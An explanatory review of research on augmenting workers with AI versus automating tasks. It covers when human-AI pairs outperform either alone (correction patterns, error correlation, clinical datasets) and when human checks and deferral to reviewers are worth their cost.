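# Augmenting Workers with AI Instead of Replacing Them, and Human Correction of AI Errors

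## What augmentation, automation and human oversight mean

Augmentation means using AI to help a person do a task better or faster. Automation means having the AI do a task with no person taking part in the individual case. Many people want employers to choose augmentation, usually arguing that a person and an AI together do better than either alone and that people catch the AI's mistakes. Researchers can test both claims with experiments and workplace records.

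### Tasks and jobs

A job consists of several tasks, and an employer can automate some while augmenting others. Radiologists read scans, decide which scan to open first, dictate reports and talk to surgeons. A hospital might automate the ordering of scans by letting software set the queue with nobody reviewing it. It might augment the reading of scans by giving radiologists a program that circles suspicious spots on a mammogram for them to judge.

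Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, measures automation and augmentation by sorting transcripts of how people use Claude. A transcript counts as automation when the user hands over a whole task, and as augmentation when the user refines a draft with the model, asks it to check work or wants to learn something. In its Economic Index report, Anthropic (2025) found automation in 77% of transcripts from its API, the interface through which businesses build Claude into their own software, and augmentation in 12%. On the Claude.ai chat site the split was nearly even. The same task can also involve both. A table in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI automation, lists 62% of conversations about preparing and grading tests as automation and 36% as augmentation. The transcripts don't show what users do after the conversation, so a lawyer who orders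 a letter in one line and then rewrites half of it counts as automation, even though this is augmentation under the definition above.

Some researchers treat the difference between augmentation and automation as a matter of degree. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) describes augmentation as partial automation, in which the AI does some subtasks and the worker does the rest. In *When Does AI Augment Work?*, Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) reserve the phrase "genuine augmentation" for workflows that meet six conditions, including a net gain after all the checking and repair work, real human control, and continued chances for workers to learn and advance. Their list is useful for judging a workplace, but using it as a definition makes it harder to test the case for augmentation, because a workflow that fails to help would not count as augmentation.

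### Machines that extend people

Long before AI could do office work, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a close partnership between people and computers in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work between decisions. People would also handle very unlikely situations, because the combined chance of many rare events is too high to ignore. In 1957 Licklider had tracked his own working hours and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time preparing to think by finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's figures to a common measure. He admitted that one person's records were weak evidence.

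Licklider distinguished this partnership from "semi-automatic" systems, in which operators do whatever engineers have failed to automate. He expected the partnership to be temporary because he thought machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of its functions. He guessed that it would last fifteen years, but wrote that the figure "may be 10 or 500".

Douglas Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, wrote about increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. His example is an architect who designs a building on a screen with a computer "clerk". The architect chooses the layout and the clerk works out consequences, for instance that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart listed four means of augmentation (artifacts, language, methodology and training), so he wanted to improve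 a trained person together with tools and methods.

Both men compared a person working with a computer to a person working alone. Licklider predicted that the partnership would perform intellectual work "much more effectively than man alone". Neither had much reason to compare it with a computer working alone, because no computer of the time could design a building. Once an AI can do the whole task, that comparison becomes the important one.

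### Two yardsticks

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pool the results of 106 experiments and distinguish two ways a person and an AI can do better together. A gain over the human means that the person with AI does better than the person alone, though the AI alone may do better still. Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, means that the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

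They illustrate the difference with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Gain over the human | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Yes, 14 points | No, 4 points below the AI |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | Yes, 9 points | Yes, 9 points above the person |

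A company that tested only its staff, with and without the tool, would call the hotel-review result a success, but using the AI's answers unchanged would have produced better results. People who score 55% can improve without noticing a single AI error if they replace enough of their own answers with those of a system that scores 73%. To beat the AI, they must also overrule it in the right places. When the final decision follows the person against the AI, it is a human correction if the person is right and a wrong override if the AI is right. The pair's lead over the AI equals the number of corrections minus the number of wrong overrides, so in the hotel task wrong overrides outnumbered corrections by about four in every hundred reviews.

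Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the test for synergy as an inequality. Let L stand for the error measured over a set of cases with known answers. The pair passes if

L(pair) < min{L(human), L(AI)}.

For the birds this gives 0.10 < min{0.19, 0.27}, which holds. For the hotel reviews it gives 0.31 < min{0.45, 0.27}, which fails. Ferrario and colleagues also point out several limits of the test. Nobody can compute it until the right answers are known, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whether to trust the AI about a current patient. A person and an AI that both perform poorly can pass by doing slightly better together. The pair can also do well on average but worse for some group of patients or applicants, and passing does not show how large the gain is or what it cost.

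Most studies cannot show synergy even if it exists, because they never test the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated review of experiments with generative AI, collected 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers, and only 171 of those effects came with a score for the AI alone. Omitting that score is reasonable where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, because the manager needs to know only how much the AI improves on the human alone. But that gain does not prove that the person should stay.

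### Forms of oversight

The second reason for keeping people involved is that they catch errors. This requires a human check, in which a person looks at an AI output before or after it takes effect and can change or stop it. Checks differ in how closely the person follows each case. A support agent may read every AI-drafted reply before sending it. A supervisor may watch a screen of live chats that the AI conducts and take over when one goes wrong. A manager may set the refund rules, let the system run, and audit samples and monthly totals. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI call roughly these three arrangements human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. By the definitions above, the first is augmentation, the second is automation in every chat that the supervisor leaves alone, and the third is automation with an audit.

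Organisations can also use deferral, in which the AI decides some cases and hands the rest to a person. A welfare office's system might send a caseworker every claim in which income records contradict the declared income. Deferral works only if the system can identify the cases it cannot handle. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that automated systems often cannot detect their own limits and may not hand over a case even when they register high uncertainty.

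In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) says human oversight should depend on risk, and be more formal and robust where a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's rights. Wu and colleagues look at three properties of the task: whether a qualified person can inspect the output and see that it is wrong, whether anyone can undo an error before it does serious harm, and how much is at stake. A draft email is easy to check and correct, and little is at stake. An AI that interviews survey respondents and rewords its questions as it goes is harder to check. A researcher who sees only the final tables cannot tell how the wording shaped the answers, so their sign-off at the end adds little.

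Human approval of every case can also become automation in practice. The EDPS gives the example of Durham Constabulary in England, which in 2017 introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating. Careful officers would also agree often with a good tool, so frequent agreement does not by itself prove that the officers had stopped judging cases themselves. Determining that would require knowing what they did when the tool was wrong.

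### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Lisanne Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft cockpits, is the classic account of why monitoring a machine is hard. Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of the rest, usually monitoring the system and taking over when it fails.

Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may have become inexperienced. Deskilling is this loss of a person's own ability after a period of working with automation or AI. An operator who takes over also lacks current knowledge of the plant's state. Bainbridge noted that manual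 operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm has no time to do this, yet a failure requires more skill than usual. She feared that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators write a log does not fix this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. She also argued that operators have "an impossible task" if they must judge the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better than they do. She recommended alarms, regular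 hands-on control or simulator practice, and more training for operators of the most reliable systems, since they get the least practice.

Her paper is an argument based on other people's studies of control rooms, and some parts apply to AI better than others. The half-hour limit applies to a supervisor who watches a system that is nearly always right, but less to an agent who reads a new draft every minute. The argument about fading skill applies to both.

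### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

A person who receives an AI's answer can accept it or reject it, and the answer can be right or wrong.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| The person rejects | Underreliance; a wrong override if the person's own answer stands | Human correction, provided the person's own answer is right |

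Overreliance is accepting AI output that one should have rejected, and underreliance is rejecting output that one should have accepted. The condition in the last cell is needed because someone who replaces a wrong diagnosis with another wrong one has noticed an error without correcting it.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. It is one cause of overreliance, but there are others, such as time pressure. A reviewer with two minutes per file may accept a bad recommendation because they have no time to look further. To measure how often people accept wrong answers, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, so many insert mistakes, called planted errors, into AI output to see whether people notice.

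### The premises of the claim

The EDPS lists "systems combining human and machine work better" among the flawed assumptions behind oversight. The bird task shows that such systems sometimes do work better, but the EDPS is right that they do not do so automatically. The argument for keeping people involved because the pair performs better and errors get caught rests on four premises: people and AI make different mistakes; people can tell when the AI is wrong; they have the time, skill and authority to act on it; and the gain is worth the resources it takes. Outperforming the human alone requires much less, since a weak performer can improve by copying a stronger one.

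People and AI can correct each other's mistakes only if they make different ones. If a radiologist misses exactly the tumours that the software misses, a second look by either adds nothing. Ferrario and colleagues cite earlier work in which people and AI models often made different mistakes. This makes synergy possible, but someone still has to pick the right answer in each case.

Telling when the AI is wrong is harder. The AI was equally accurate in the hotel and bird tasks, but people improved on it in only one of them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it, which would mean that human checking works worst where the AI is strongest. Learning from feedback may help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues'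 2024 results, found tentative evidence of higher synergy in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out. AI explanations were associated with positive synergy when participants got this feedback and with negative synergy when they did not. The studies also differed in other ways, so these comparisons don't show that feedback was the cause. Many jobs also provide little feedback. A recruiter, for example, rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done.

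A reviewer who spots an error must also be able to act on it. Wu and colleagues consider oversight meaningful only when the reviewer has competence, time, information and authority, and they stress that competence lapses unless the organisation keeps giving people real review work and exposure to AI failures. Some reviewers lack authority from the start. In 2020 the UK exams regulator Ofqual adjusted school grades with an algorithm, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Formal authority may not be enough either, because an employee who wrongly overrules the system may have to answer for it.

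Human oversight also takes time and effort. Bainbridge described a study in which performance got worse with computer aid, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Ferrario and colleagues argue that researchers should look for "efficient complementarity", a gain large enough to justify the extra effort, time and training. Ordinary business statistics seldom allow that calculation. Wu and colleagues report that 70.7% of firms in Singapore that had adopted AI noticed better worker productivity, but the survey did not capture the full cost of the hours staff spent checking and repairing the output.

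## Theory: when a human and an AI together can beat either alone

Whether a human and an AI together beat either alone depends on how they settle their disagreements. Researchers can prove this by counting for any task where they can check the person's answer alone, the AI's answer and the final decision against the truth.

Suppose a radiologist looks at a knee scan, decides whether it shows a lesion, sees the AI's answer and then makes a final decision. Each of the three answers is right (1) or wrong (0), so every scan falls into one of eight patterns, written as three digits for the person, the AI and the final decision, in that order. Pattern 101 is a human correction, and pattern 010 is a wrong override.

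Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi build their theory on these patterns in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of ways to measure reliance on AI, contrasts this kind of coding with an older approach that looks mainly at the accuracy of final decisions. Final accuracy alone cannot show whether a doctor who got the answer right followed good advice or resisted bad advice. The table lists the patterns and gives their counts in two medical studies.

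| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Both wrong, final decision wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | Both wrong, final decision right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | Wrong override | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | Person swaps a wrong answer for the AI's right one | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | Person swaps a right answer for the AI's wrong one | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | Human correction | 202 | 954 |
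| 110 | Both right, final decision wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 111 | All right | 947 | 6,464 |
| | Total | 1,548 | 10,580 |

### From patterns to accuracy

Write P(101) for the share of cases with pattern 101, and so on. The final decision is right in patterns 001, 011, 101 and 111. The AI is right in 010, 011, 110 and 111. Subtracting one sum from the other removes the patterns they share:

pair − AI = P(101) − P(010) + P(001) − P(110).

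The person is right in 100, 101, 110 and 111, so the same subtraction gives

pair − human = P(011) − P(100) + P(001) − P(110).

In patterns 001 and 110 the person and the AI gave the same answer to a yes-or-no question and the final decision went the other way. People seldom do this. If they never do, which Campagner and colleagues call Agreement, both terms are zero and the equations shrink to

pair − AI = P(101) − P(010) and pair − human = P(011) − P(100).

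A human and an AI working together beat the AI alone only if the human corrects the AI's errors more often than they replace its right answers with wrong ones. The pair beats the human alone only if the human swaps their own wrong answers for the AI's right ones more often than they abandon right answers of their own. Cases where the human, the AI and the pair would all be right don't affect either comparison, so a reviewer who correctly approves a thousand good outputs adds nothing to the pair's lead over the AI.

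### The theorems

Campagner and colleagues give names to the two conditions. Let X be the truth, H the person's answer, A the AI's answer and F the final decision. Human Correction (HC) holds if

Pr(A ≠ X | F = H ≠ A) > ½,

which means that when the final decision follows the person against the AI, the AI is wrong more than half the time. This is the same as P(101) > P(010). Algorithmic Correction (AC) is the mirror image, Pr(H ≠ X | F = A ≠ H) > ½, or P(011) > P(100).

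Their first theorem states that under Agreement, synergy occurs exactly when HC and AC both hold. If the AI is the more accurate member, HC alone decides the matter, because a pair that beats the better member also beats the worse one. If the person is more accurate, AC alone decides it. A second theorem relaxes Agreement: HC and AC still guarantee synergy as long as P(001) is at least as large as P(110). The exact condition, which needs no assumption about Agreement, is

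P(101) − P(010) > P(110) − P(001) and P(011) − P(100) > P(110) − P(001).

These inequalities come from requiring each difference in the two full equations above to be greater than zero. The theorems therefore follow from arithmetic and hold in any data of this form. They do not predict which pairs will succeed, but they show which numbers a researcher has to count.

Synergy is different from appropriate reliance, which many researchers treat as the goal. Campagner and colleagues define appropriate reliance as accepting right advice more often than not when one's own answer was wrong, and rejecting wrong advice more often than not when one's own answer was right. Suppose that in 100 cases, the AI is right and the person wrong in 30, and the person is right and the AI wrong in 10. If the person accepts 20 of the 30 right answers and rejects 6 of the 10 wrong ones, they meet both conditions.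 But they have corrected 6 of the AI's errors and overridden 10 of its right answers, so the pair's accuracy is four percentage points lower than the AI's alone.

### Two datasets worked through

In the knee MRI study, 12 radiologists in Italy used a simulated AI, whose advice the researchers supplied. Radiologists alone were right in 76% of decisions, the AI in 80% and the pair in 77%. When the two disagreed, the radiologists corrected the AI 202 times and wrongly overrode it 238 times, a net loss of 36 right decisions. They rarely changed an answer they shared with the AI, but these changes reduced the total by another 10 (1 gained, 11 lost). The pair therefore made 46 fewer right decisions than the AI out of 1,548, a loss of 3.0 points, and 15 more than the radiologists alone, a gain of 1.0 point. The pair would have beaten the AI if the radiologists had given up 47 of those 238 wrong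 answers.

In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (2022), Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues asked 21 endoscopists to judge from 504 short colonoscopy videos whether a colorectal growth was an adenoma, a type that can turn into cancer. Accuracy was 77% for the endoscopists alone, 73% for the AI and 80% for the pair. The endoscopists corrected the AI 954 times and wrongly overrode it 251 times, a net gain of 703 right decisions. They gained another 72 by departing from answers they had shared with the AI. In total, the pair made 775 more right decisions than the AI alone (7.3 percentage points) and 359 more than the endoscopists alone (3.4 points).

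The endoscopists managed this by judging the AI's confidence from its display, which changed from frame to frame and sometimes showed no diagnosis. They took this as a sign of uncertainty. When they had disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 28% of the time if its confidence seemed very low and 89% of the time if it seemed very high. Their judgments were informative, since the AI was right in 67% of the cases where they rated its confidence very low and 91% of those where they rated it very high.

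The size of the synergy depends on how the AI is scored, however. The 73% figure counts as an error every case where an endoscopist found the AI's output uncertain or did not notice it. Without those cases the AI scored 84.9%, above the pair's 80.2%, though the two figures cover different sets of cases and the AI's output was probably uncertain more often on harder cases. When a program read the AI's display instead, and undecided outputs still counted as errors, the AI scored 79.3%, less than one point below the pair. Counting a non-answer as an error makes sense if the alternative to the pair is an AI working alone. A hospital could instead use deferral, keeping the AI's clear answers and sending the other cases to an endoscopist, which would be harder for the pair to beat.

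Endoscopists judged each clip without the AI's diagnosis, then saw it again with the diagnosis at least two weeks later. Some changes of mind were probably ordinary inconsistency between the two viewings. That would help explain the 173 cases in which the endoscopist's first diagnosis and the AI's were both right but the final diagnosis was wrong.

### Seven datasets and the "dominance trap"

Campagner and colleagues counted the patterns in seven clinical datasets and found synergy in three.

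| Dataset | Human | AI | Pair | Corrections | Wrong overrides | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 202 | 238 | No |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 71 | 102 | No |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 410 | 649 | No |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 336 | 350 | No |
| Spinal X-rays | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 45 | 9 | Yes |
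| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 494 | 345 | Yes |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 954 | 251 | Yes |

AC held in all seven datasets, so the AI always helped the clinicians. HC failed in the four datasets without synergy, where the AI alone was more accurate than the clinicians alone. Campagner and colleagues call this the dominance trap, in which a strong AI discourages people from intervening, so they stop catching its errors.

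In the four failures, the main problem was that clinicians relied on the AI too little, rather than deferring to it too much. When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the AI's answer in only 9% to 16% of cases. When they were initially wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer in 59% to 84% of cases.

Much of this pattern would appear even if people's vigilance never changed. If the AI is more accurate, it must be the only one that is right more often than the person is. In the knee data, the AI alone was right in 284 cases and the radiologist alone in 223. Radiologists who kept their own answer at the same rate in both groups would therefore make more wrong overrides than corrections. To beat the AI, they had to keep their right answers at more than about 1.27 times the rate at which they kept their wrong ones (284 divided by 223). They kept 91%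 of their right answers and 84% of their wrong ones, a ratio of 1.08. The further ahead the AI is, the better the person must be at judging when to overrule it. In the bleeding dataset, where the AI led by ten points, the ratio had to exceed 2.1 but was only 1.3.

We can't tell from the seven datasets which explanation is right, because nobody randomly assigned clinicians to stronger and weaker AIs. Five of the seven used simulated AI, whose mistakes may not resemble those of a real product. The largest gain, nine points on spinal X-rays, is based on seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

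### Shared mistakes

When the person and the AI both get a yes-or-no question wrong, their answers match, so nothing seems amiss. A pair that always chooses one of its members' answers therefore can't be more accurate than 1 − P(both wrong). Both were wrong in 5.4% of the knee decisions and 13.0% of the colorectal ones, so the maximum accuracies are 94.6% and 87.0%.

Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proposes comparing a pair's score with that of an oracle that always picks the better answer. By construction, no pair that only chooses between two answers can beat the oracle. This benchmark is too strict for deciding whether to keep a person involved, because the oracle is not an option employers actually have, but it shows how much a pair could still improve.

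Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, measure the overlap by error correlation, the correlation between "the person is wrong" and "the AI is wrong" across cases. If e stands for each member's error rate and ρ for the correlation, then

P(both wrong) = e(H)·e(AI) + ρ·√[e(H)(1 − e(H))·e(AI)(1 − e(AI))].

When ρ = 0, the human and the AI err together only by chance. Putting the counts above into the formula gives a correlation of about 0.04 for the knee data and 0.36 for the colorectal data, so errors were less correlated in the pair that failed than in the pair that succeeded. The knee radiologists could in theory have beaten the AI by over 14 points, but they did not beat it at all.

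Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, studied error overlap with the human choice taken out. They had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories such as bear, oven and boat, and rate their confidence. Five image-recognition networks sorted the same pictures. A statistical model then combined the answers of two people, two networks, or one person and one network. It estimated a correlation of about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks, but only about 0.4 between a person and a network. For two equally good members, the accuracy of the combination rises with

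(a/σ)·√(2/(1 + ρ)),

where a/σ measures how clearly one member alone separates the right label from the wrong ones. At ρ = 1 the root equals 1 and a second opinion is worthless. At 0.7 it strengthens the signal by 8%, and at 0.4 by 20%.

Mixed pairs therefore often beat both kinds of unmixed pair. Steyvers and colleagues call this complementarity, which is a different test from synergy. A network somewhat less accurate than a person could add more than a second person would. This worked only when their accuracy was similar, within a fairly narrow range, and even uncorrelated errors would have widened that range without removing its limits. Because software merged the answers, the study measures how much useful information the person and the network had between them, not whether people would have used it.

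The networks in that study were image classifiers, and language models may share more mistakes with people. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.22 on forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments, and 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. Something other than shared ignorance may be inflating the ForecastBench figure, because the human forecasts there had a mean squared error of 0.51, about twice the 0.25 that someone would score by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question.

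Byun and Wilder then tried to make the models err differently by changing their instructions. Telling the model to anticipate and correct human errors raised the ForecastBench correlation to 0.995, while asking for contrarian reasoning cut it to 0.50. The correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task.

They care about the sign because of a problem that arises before anyone knows how good the AI is. Suppose a scientist is choosing which experiments to run and can ask a model for predictions, but will learn its accuracy only by running them. Under their model, in which both sides make normally distributed errors, the scientist can be sure of gaining from the AI only if

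γ < δ·Var(H | θ)/Var(H).

Here θ is the truth, δ is the least the AI's forecast could covary with it, and γ is the most the two sides' errors could covary. The fraction is the share of variation in the scientist's forecasts that is noise. If the errors have zero or negative correlation, any AI known to be at least somewhat informative meets the condition. If the errors are positively correlated, the AI must be better or the scientist worse for the condition to hold, and when the scientist's forecasts contain little noise, the condition allows very little correlation. Meeting the condition guarantees a gain over the scientist alone, but not synergy.

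### Why no fixed rule guarantees synergy

A human and an AI can each state how sure they are, and a fixed rule can combine their probabilities into one answer, for instance by averaging them or by following whoever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, study such rules for yes-or-no questions. They assume each member's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that among the cases a member rates at 70%, the answer is yes in 70%. They prove that any rule that never does worse than the less accurate member must essentially follow the same member every time, except that it may follow another member who is completely certain.

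Their proof constructs situations in which a given rule fails. The same method yields a small example with 34 patients.

| Patients | Truth | Doctor's probability of illness | AI's probability of illness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Healthy | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | Healthy | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | Ill | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | Ill | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 12 | Ill | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 12 | Ill | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |

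Both members are perfectly calibrated. For example, the doctor gives five patients a 0.4 probability of illness, and two of them are ill. If a probability above 0.5 counts as a diagnosis of illness, the doctor and the AI each diagnose 29 patients correctly. Averaging their probabilities leads to a diagnosis of illness for every patient, which is correct for 28, fewer than either member alone. Following the more confident member also leads to 28 correct diagnoses.

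Averaging fails because a probability that is accurate on its own can mislead once the other member's answer is known. In this example, the patient is always healthy when one member gives 0.4 and the other gives 0.8. Someone with records of both members' answers for each patient could learn this and get all 34 right. Without such records, it is safest to follow the doctor except when the AI is certain. That gets 31 right here, and with calibrated members it can never do worse than the doctor alone.

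The theorem covers rules that use a calibrated probability for every case, so it is broader than Campagner and colleagues describe. They present it as a limit on rules that use only each side's overall accuracy. Rules with only that information have no safe way to do better than follow the more accurate side.

Peng and colleagues identify two ways to avoid this problem. The first is to pool the answers of members whose errors are independent, as in Condorcet's eighteenth-century theorem that a majority of independent jurors, each more often right than wrong, is more accurate than any one of them. But nobody can ensure that a doctor and an AI err independently. The second is to learn from past cases how the two sides' answers relate to each other and to the truth, and assign new cases accordingly. For deferral, a hospital would need scans that radiologists had read unaided, that the AI had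 also read, and whose true diagnosis later became known. Even with this data, synergy is impossible if one side does at least as well as the other on every type of case and the combined performance on each type lies between the two, according to a 2022 result by Donahue and colleagues that Ferrario cites.

The theorem concerns guarantees, so it does not show how often a sensible rule fails in practice. The endoscopists, for example, did well by weighing their own confidence against the AI's. Unlike a fixed rule, a person can also look at the scan again after disagreeing with the AI.

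### Tasks that do not fit the patterns

The eight patterns apply only when the human and the AI give separate answers and there is a correct answer to check them against. A consultant who writes a market analysis with an AI may have neither. The consultant might ask for an outline, reject half of it, see from the rest that something is missing, and ask a better question. The consultant never gives an unaided answer to compare with the AI's, and the finished analysis may contain ideas that neither would have produced alone. Guo and colleagues exclude such dialogue from their results for this reason. Researchers can still test for synergy here by having judges score work done by people alone, by the AI alone and by both together, but they cannot tell how much of the difference in scores comes from corrections and how much from wrong overrides.

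This analysis only partly fits tasks with many possible answers. A doctor may suspect pneumonia while the AI suggests heart failure, and the disagreement may lead the doctor to order a test that reveals a blood clot in the lung. Both were wrong alone but the pair was right, which is pattern 001. In a yes-or-no task, this pattern arises only when someone rejects an answer both sides gave. In the doctor's case it comes from useful collaboration, and it lets the pair exceed the ceiling of 1 − P(both wrong).

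Combining human and AI judgments can help even more with numerical estimates. If a planner forecasts sales of 80 units, the AI forecasts 120 and actual sales are 100, the average of the two forecasts is exactly right. Ferrario proves that for numerical estimates scored by squared error, a blend can beat even the oracle. For yes-or-no questions where the human and the AI each state a probability, no rule whose result stays between the two probabilities can beat the oracle under the usual scoring methods.

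Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. A pair that misses fewer cancers than the AI but orders more needless biopsies can have lower accuracy and still be better for patients.

Many workplaces have no record of whether staff would have been right without the AI, because staff see its answer before forming their own. An auditor can still compare the human-AI pair with the AI alone by counting how often staff corrected a wrong output and how often they changed a right output to a wrong one. Comparing the pair with the human alone requires a separate group who work without the AI. None of these counts includes the time staff spend checking.

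## Theory: when a human check is worth its cost

A human check can catch errors and still not be worth its cost, because reviewers take time and sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones. Its value depends on how often the AI is wrong, how well the reviewer tells right answers from wrong ones, and the costs of an error and of the check.

### A cost rule

Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer then fixes the error, and s the chance that the reviewer spoils an answer that was right. Let L be the loss from a wrong answer and c the cost of checking one case. A check prevents an expected loss of p·d·L and causes an expected loss of (1 − p)·s·L, so it pays when

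p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·s·L.

Suppose an insurer uses AI to decide claims. A wrong decision costs $1,000, and reviewers correct 60% of wrong decisions but change 1% of right ones to wrong. The table gives the value of a check at different error rates.

| AI error rate | Loss prevented per claim | Loss caused per claim | Most the insurer should pay for a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $120 | $8.00 | $112.00 |
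| 5% | $30 | $9.50 | $20.50 |
| 2% | $12 | $9.80 | $2.20 |
| 1% | $6 | $9.90 | Nothing: a free check loses $3.90 |

Even a free check does harm when p is below s/(d + s) = 0.01/0.61, or about 1.6%. Reviewers then introduce more errors than they fix, so Campagner and colleagues' Human Correction condition fails. A $5 check is justified only if the AI is wrong at least 2.5% of the time. Training reviewers to spoil fewer right answers lowers the 1.6% threshold much more than training them to catch more errors. Cutting s from 1% to 0.1% lowers it to 0.17%, while raising d from 60% to 90% lowers it to 1.1%.

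*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements, derives the same rule in different notation. It combines both of the reviewer's failings into one number, the error rate that remains after review. Because the rule depends on L, no single AI confidence cutoff for review is right for every item. An account number may be worth checking when an equally uncertain product description is not.

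*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who weighs the AI's information correctly, and finds that this person always adds something, so automation is never the best choice. It then models correlation neglect, in which the person treats the AI's opinion as new evidence even though it partly repeats what they already know. In that case, the AI alone outperforms the pair once it is capable enough. If the AI's information overlaps heavily with the person's, this happens as soon as the AI is better than the person.

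An organisation can use the cost rule only if it has measured p, and it takes many cases to establish that an error rate is low. If auditors find no errors in n independent cases, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below η only when n is at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − η). Showing that the insurer's AI is below the 1.6% floor takes about 180 correct decisions in a row, and showing that it errs less than once in 1,000 takes 2,995. Cases that resemble each other, such as invoices on one supplier's template, provide less evidence than independent ones. The insurer also has to measure d and s, for instance by planting errors and having a second person re-examine a sample of the reviewers' decisions.

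### Deferral

Checking every case wastes effort if the AI's errors are concentrated in a few cases. Suppose the insurer's AI is wrong on 2% of claims, and a check costs $5 but is worth only $2.20 on average. Checking all claims then loses $2,800 per 1,000 claims. But if 90% of claims are routine, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 10% are unusual, with an error rate of 15.5%, checking only the 100 unusual claims in every 1,000 gains $7,955.

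Deferral does this case by case, usually by sending a human reviewer the cases in which the AI is least confident. Breast-screening trials that sort scans by risk use the same idea. The method goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a pattern-recognition machine should refuse to answer. If the reviewer never makes mistakes, Chow's rule sends a case to the reviewer when the AI's chance of error on it exceeds c/L.

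Chow's rule depends only on the AI, so it would hand over a difficult case even to a person who is worse at such cases than the AI. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) introduced "learning to defer", which trains the AI to take account of the person's strengths and weaknesses. At each rate of deferral, the paper's models were more accurate than models that handed over cases without regard to who would decide them. The best ones also beat both the decision-maker alone and an ordinary classifier alone.

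*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed how to train such a system from examples of the expert's past decisions. A classifier predicts the answer, and a rejector chooses between that prediction and the expert. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the score they minimise in training is consistent, meaning that with enough data, minimising it leads to the best possible division of cases. Later work added the cost of the expert's time. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), the penalty for deferring a case is α if the expert gets it wrong, plus a fixed β for asking; α and β correspond to L and c above. Other researchers added limits on reviewers' workload and choices among several experts.

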